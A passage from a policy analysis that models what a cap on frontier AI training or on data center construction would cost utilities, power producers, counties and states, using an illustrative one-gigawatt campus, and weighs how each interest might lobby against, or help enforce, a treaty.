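The Sanders and Casar bill would create another risk for creditors. A company that broke the bill's training pause would face forfeiture of its assets, Live Trading News reports. A utility could then have to collect minimum charges from a customer whose property the government had taken. Congress could prevent much of this uncertainty by stating in the law that power bills remain due and that utilities are paid first.

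### A one-gigawatt campus under three limits

Suppose an AI developer rents a 1 GW campus from a separate owner. As in Ohio, the local utility only delivers the power, and an independent producer sells it. The other assumptions are illustrative:

- When full, the campus draws 1,000 MW around the clock. Half goes to research and half to serving customers. Large training runs use 15 percent of the research half, or 75 MW.
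- The developer pays the owner $10 billion a year whether or not it uses the chips, and also pays for the electricity.
- The utility charges $10 a month per kilowatt for delivery and bills for at least 85 percent of the contracted 1,000 MW.
- The producer charges $80 per megawatt-hour for what the campus takes and can resell the rest at $50.
- The computers cost $30 billion, and the owner replaces a fifth of them each year but stops replacing idle ones. The county taxes them at $1.25 per $100 of assessed value, with the same depreciation as in the Loudoun example.
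- The state exempts the computers from sales tax but collects 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, as Virginia does.

A cap on large runs idles 75 MW, and a ban on all research at the site idles 500 MW. For the limit on data centers, suppose that only half the campus exists when construction has to stop, although the owner has already contracted for delivery to all of it. If no other use replaces the lost computing, the main losses are:

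utility's loss = (1,000 MW − MW billed) × $120,000

producer's loss = idle MW × 8,760 hours × ($80 − $50)

| Loss in the third year | Large runs stop | All research stops | Construction stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $750 million of rent for idle chips | $5 billion of rent for idle chips | Half the computing it planned |
| Data center owner | None while the developer pays | None while the developer pays | $5 billion of expected rent, less the cost of building |
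| Utility | $9 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Power producer | $20 million | $131 million | $131 million |
| County | $5 million | $34 million | $56 million |
| State | $7 million | $48 million | $48 million |

The minimum bill limits the utility's loss to $18 million however little power the campus uses. If the developer had devoted 80 percent of the campus to large runs, a cap on those runs would cost the producer $210 million a year and the utility still only $18 million. The producer would also lose more if many campuses went idle at once and the resale price fell to $40. A ban on research would then cost the producer $175 million instead of $131 million, though a contract like Talen's would shift much of that loss to the buyer.

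A construction ban would leave the owner paying $42 million a year for electricity delivery to the half of the campus it could not build. The county could lose another $34 million if officials treated new servers as a prohibited upgrade, because the computers in the finished half would age without being replaced. The utility might do better than the table shows if it had not yet built the equipment for the second half.

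**If inference fills the site**, the campus draws 1,000 MW again under the first two limits, and the utility, producer, county and state lose nothing. The developer earns money from chips that had been a research expense, though it gives up whatever its next model would have brought in. A construction ban still costs everyone in the table something, because the unbuilt half can't serve customers. But it also makes finished data centers scarcer, so the owner might be able to charge more for the half it had built.

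The owner would fare worst if the developer went bankrupt. The owner would then lose the whole $10 billion a year and, depending on who had signed the contracts, could also owe the minimum bill. An owner with few other assets might then default too, and the utility would have to rely on the collateral it held.

In the research case, the utility, producer, county and state together lose $231 million a year, less than a twentieth of what the developer pays for idle chips. If AI draws 20 GW worldwide and research uses 3.8 GW of that, as in the earlier estimate, such losses would total about $1.8 billion a year worldwide, even if none of the chips were put to another use. Governments could afford to compensate power suppliers and hosts for that amount. It excludes the growth that suppliers and hosts expect, which matters more to several of them.

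### The likely response of each interest

The table assumes an international agreement that limits frontier training but lets developers run finished models.

| Interest | Likely response | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated utilities | Seek compensation | They can recover most past spending but would build less | A construction ban would make them oppose it |
| Independent power producers | Oppose | Prices could fall as soon as governments announced a cap | Strong demand for inference, or high minimum payments |
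| Turbine makers | Oppose | Customers can give up reservations cheaply | Orders from utilities replacing old plants |
| Gas suppliers | Oppose mildly | They have many other buyers | A pipeline that serves a single campus |
| Nuclear developers | Seek compensation | They need a committed buyer to borrow | A subsidy or another buyer |
| Data center owners | Accept | Tenants owe rent and can serve customers | Weak tenants, or a ban on building |
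| Building trades unions | Oppose | They depend on new projects | Guaranteed work elsewhere |
| Host counties | Accept | Existing sites keep paying tax | Owners that stop replacing servers |
| State governments | Accept, or support where governors want a pause | They collect little from new equipment | Large losses of construction jobs |
| Gulf governments | Oppose, then comply if the United States insists | They want an AI industry but need American chips | A role hosting inspected training |

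Utilities would probably ask for compensation in the name of their customers. That would suit the new Congress. Mark McCarthy of Georgetown University expects it to focus on protecting households from data centers' power costs, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). A fund that repaid households for unused plants would be easier to defend than one that compensated shareholders for lost growth.

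Producers still have time to protect themselves. Sahay reports that Vistra is negotiating contracts for existing and planned gas plants. It can therefore ask for higher minimum payments before it commits more money. States can protect themselves by attaching conditions to tax breaks. On October 29, Louisiana announced that companies seeking data center exemptions must commit to protecting existing customers from added infrastructure costs, according to Biz New Orleans. The state could also require those commitments to remain in force under a training cap.

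Construction unions might gain for a while if governments announced a limit on data centers in advance. After the elections, Goldman Sachs strategist Rich Privorotsky suggested that some companies could bring spending forward into 2027 to start projects before state rules take effect, Live Trading News reports. A similar rush before an international limit would give union members more work at first and less later, and would leave more half-finished projects for someone to pay for.

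Few of these interests have a reason to actively support a cap. The most plausible supporters are governors who already want to slow construction, because a cap could take some pressure off their grids without making their state the only one to turn investment away. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause. But Cleanview stresses that these politicians want temporary pauses and new rules, so a governor who wants data centers to cover their own costs may be happy to host them once they do.

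### Whether a training-only cap would divide power companies from AI developers

Negotiators might try to keep energy companies from opposing a cap by limiting training and expressly protecting inference. In the one-gigawatt example, the developer could lose billions of dollars while the utility lost almost nothing. A utility has little reason to fight limits on training if its customer would pay the same bill for running inference. Some utilities also have other customers waiting. Oncor has requests for 19 GW from outside the data center industry, more than 55 percent of its record peak demand, though T&D World considers it unlikely that all of them will go ahead.

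Utilities and developers both depend on expected growth. GE Vernova's shares fell 8.6 percent after Amodei merely called for slower development, finanzen.at reported. Southern may raise its five-year capital plan from $85 billion to $100 billion if its utilities build more plants themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia PSC changes loom as Southern posts strong earnings* (2026). A cap would be most likely to reduce investment that Southern hasn't committed to yet.

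For a regulated utility, that loss is smaller than the headline suggests. If shareholders financed half of Southern's extra $15 billion, and commissions allowed them 10 percent when they would have accepted 8, the extra profit would start at:

$15 billion × 50% × (10% − 8%) = $150 million a year

Southern earned about $2 billion in the third quarter. Duke is even less exposed in the near term, because the faster growth it expects from 2028 comes from projects that have already signed service agreements, Sideris told investors.

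A cap on the largest runs could therefore split regulated utilities from AI developers, especially if the law guaranteed that customers would keep paying. It would be much less likely to win over turbine makers or power producers, whose income depends more directly on how fast demand grows. Utilities would be harder to persuade to accept a cap on all research, because they could not be sure of finding enough customers to fill half of every campus.

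### Blocking a treaty and weakening its enforcement

None of these groups needs to block a training cap while Trump opposes even a slowdown. A later president would need 67 Senate votes for a treaty if every senator voted. The day after the election, NBC News projected 54 Democratic senators and 44 Republicans, with two seats undecided, according to Live Trading News. In a Senate like that one, a treaty would still need 13 more votes if all 54 Democrats supported it. Republicans could defeat it by themselves, so energy companies would mostly be adding to existing opposition.

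Building trades unions could do more to change the result, because they have influence with Democrats. Every Democrat they persuaded to vote no would force supporters to find another Republican. Warner and Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania have already rejected a moratorium, though neither has had to vote on an agreement that also restrained China. Utilities have employees and customers in every state and could lobby widely, but they might settle in exchange for compensation. Power producers and turbine makers have a stronger motive but fewer local voters. Counties have no vote, and a governor can only try to persuade the state's senators.

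Utilities, producers and unions already lobby Congress, and they could keep fighting a cap there even after losing the vote on the treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. An executive agreement would avoid the two-thirds vote but would probably need such a law too, since no existing statute clearly lets the government cap private training. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and they pass through committees where companies can ask for exemptions, higher thresholds or smaller penalties.

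The Sanders and Casar bill would adjust its training threshold every year, and opponents could seek a higher one each time. Cutting a regulator's staff is a common way to weaken it, but doing so during the pause would backfire because developers could not resume training until the new AI department was fully staffed.

Utilities could also help inspectors find undeclared data centers, because their records show where large amounts of power are going. A utility that resisted sharing customer data could slow that search. The federal Energy Information Administration has begun collecting some figures on data centers' energy use, Cama reports. Inspectors could not tell from meter readings whether a known site was training models or running them for customers.

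State governments could refuse to help enforce a cap, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal program. But they could not license a training run that federal law prohibited, and federal inspectors could work without them. States and counties have more power to make a cap stricter in practice than to loosen it, because they can deny permits or grid connections to sites that an agreement would allow. A Gulf government could resist more directly than any American host, by refusing to join the agreement or admit inspectors, but it would risk its supply of chips.
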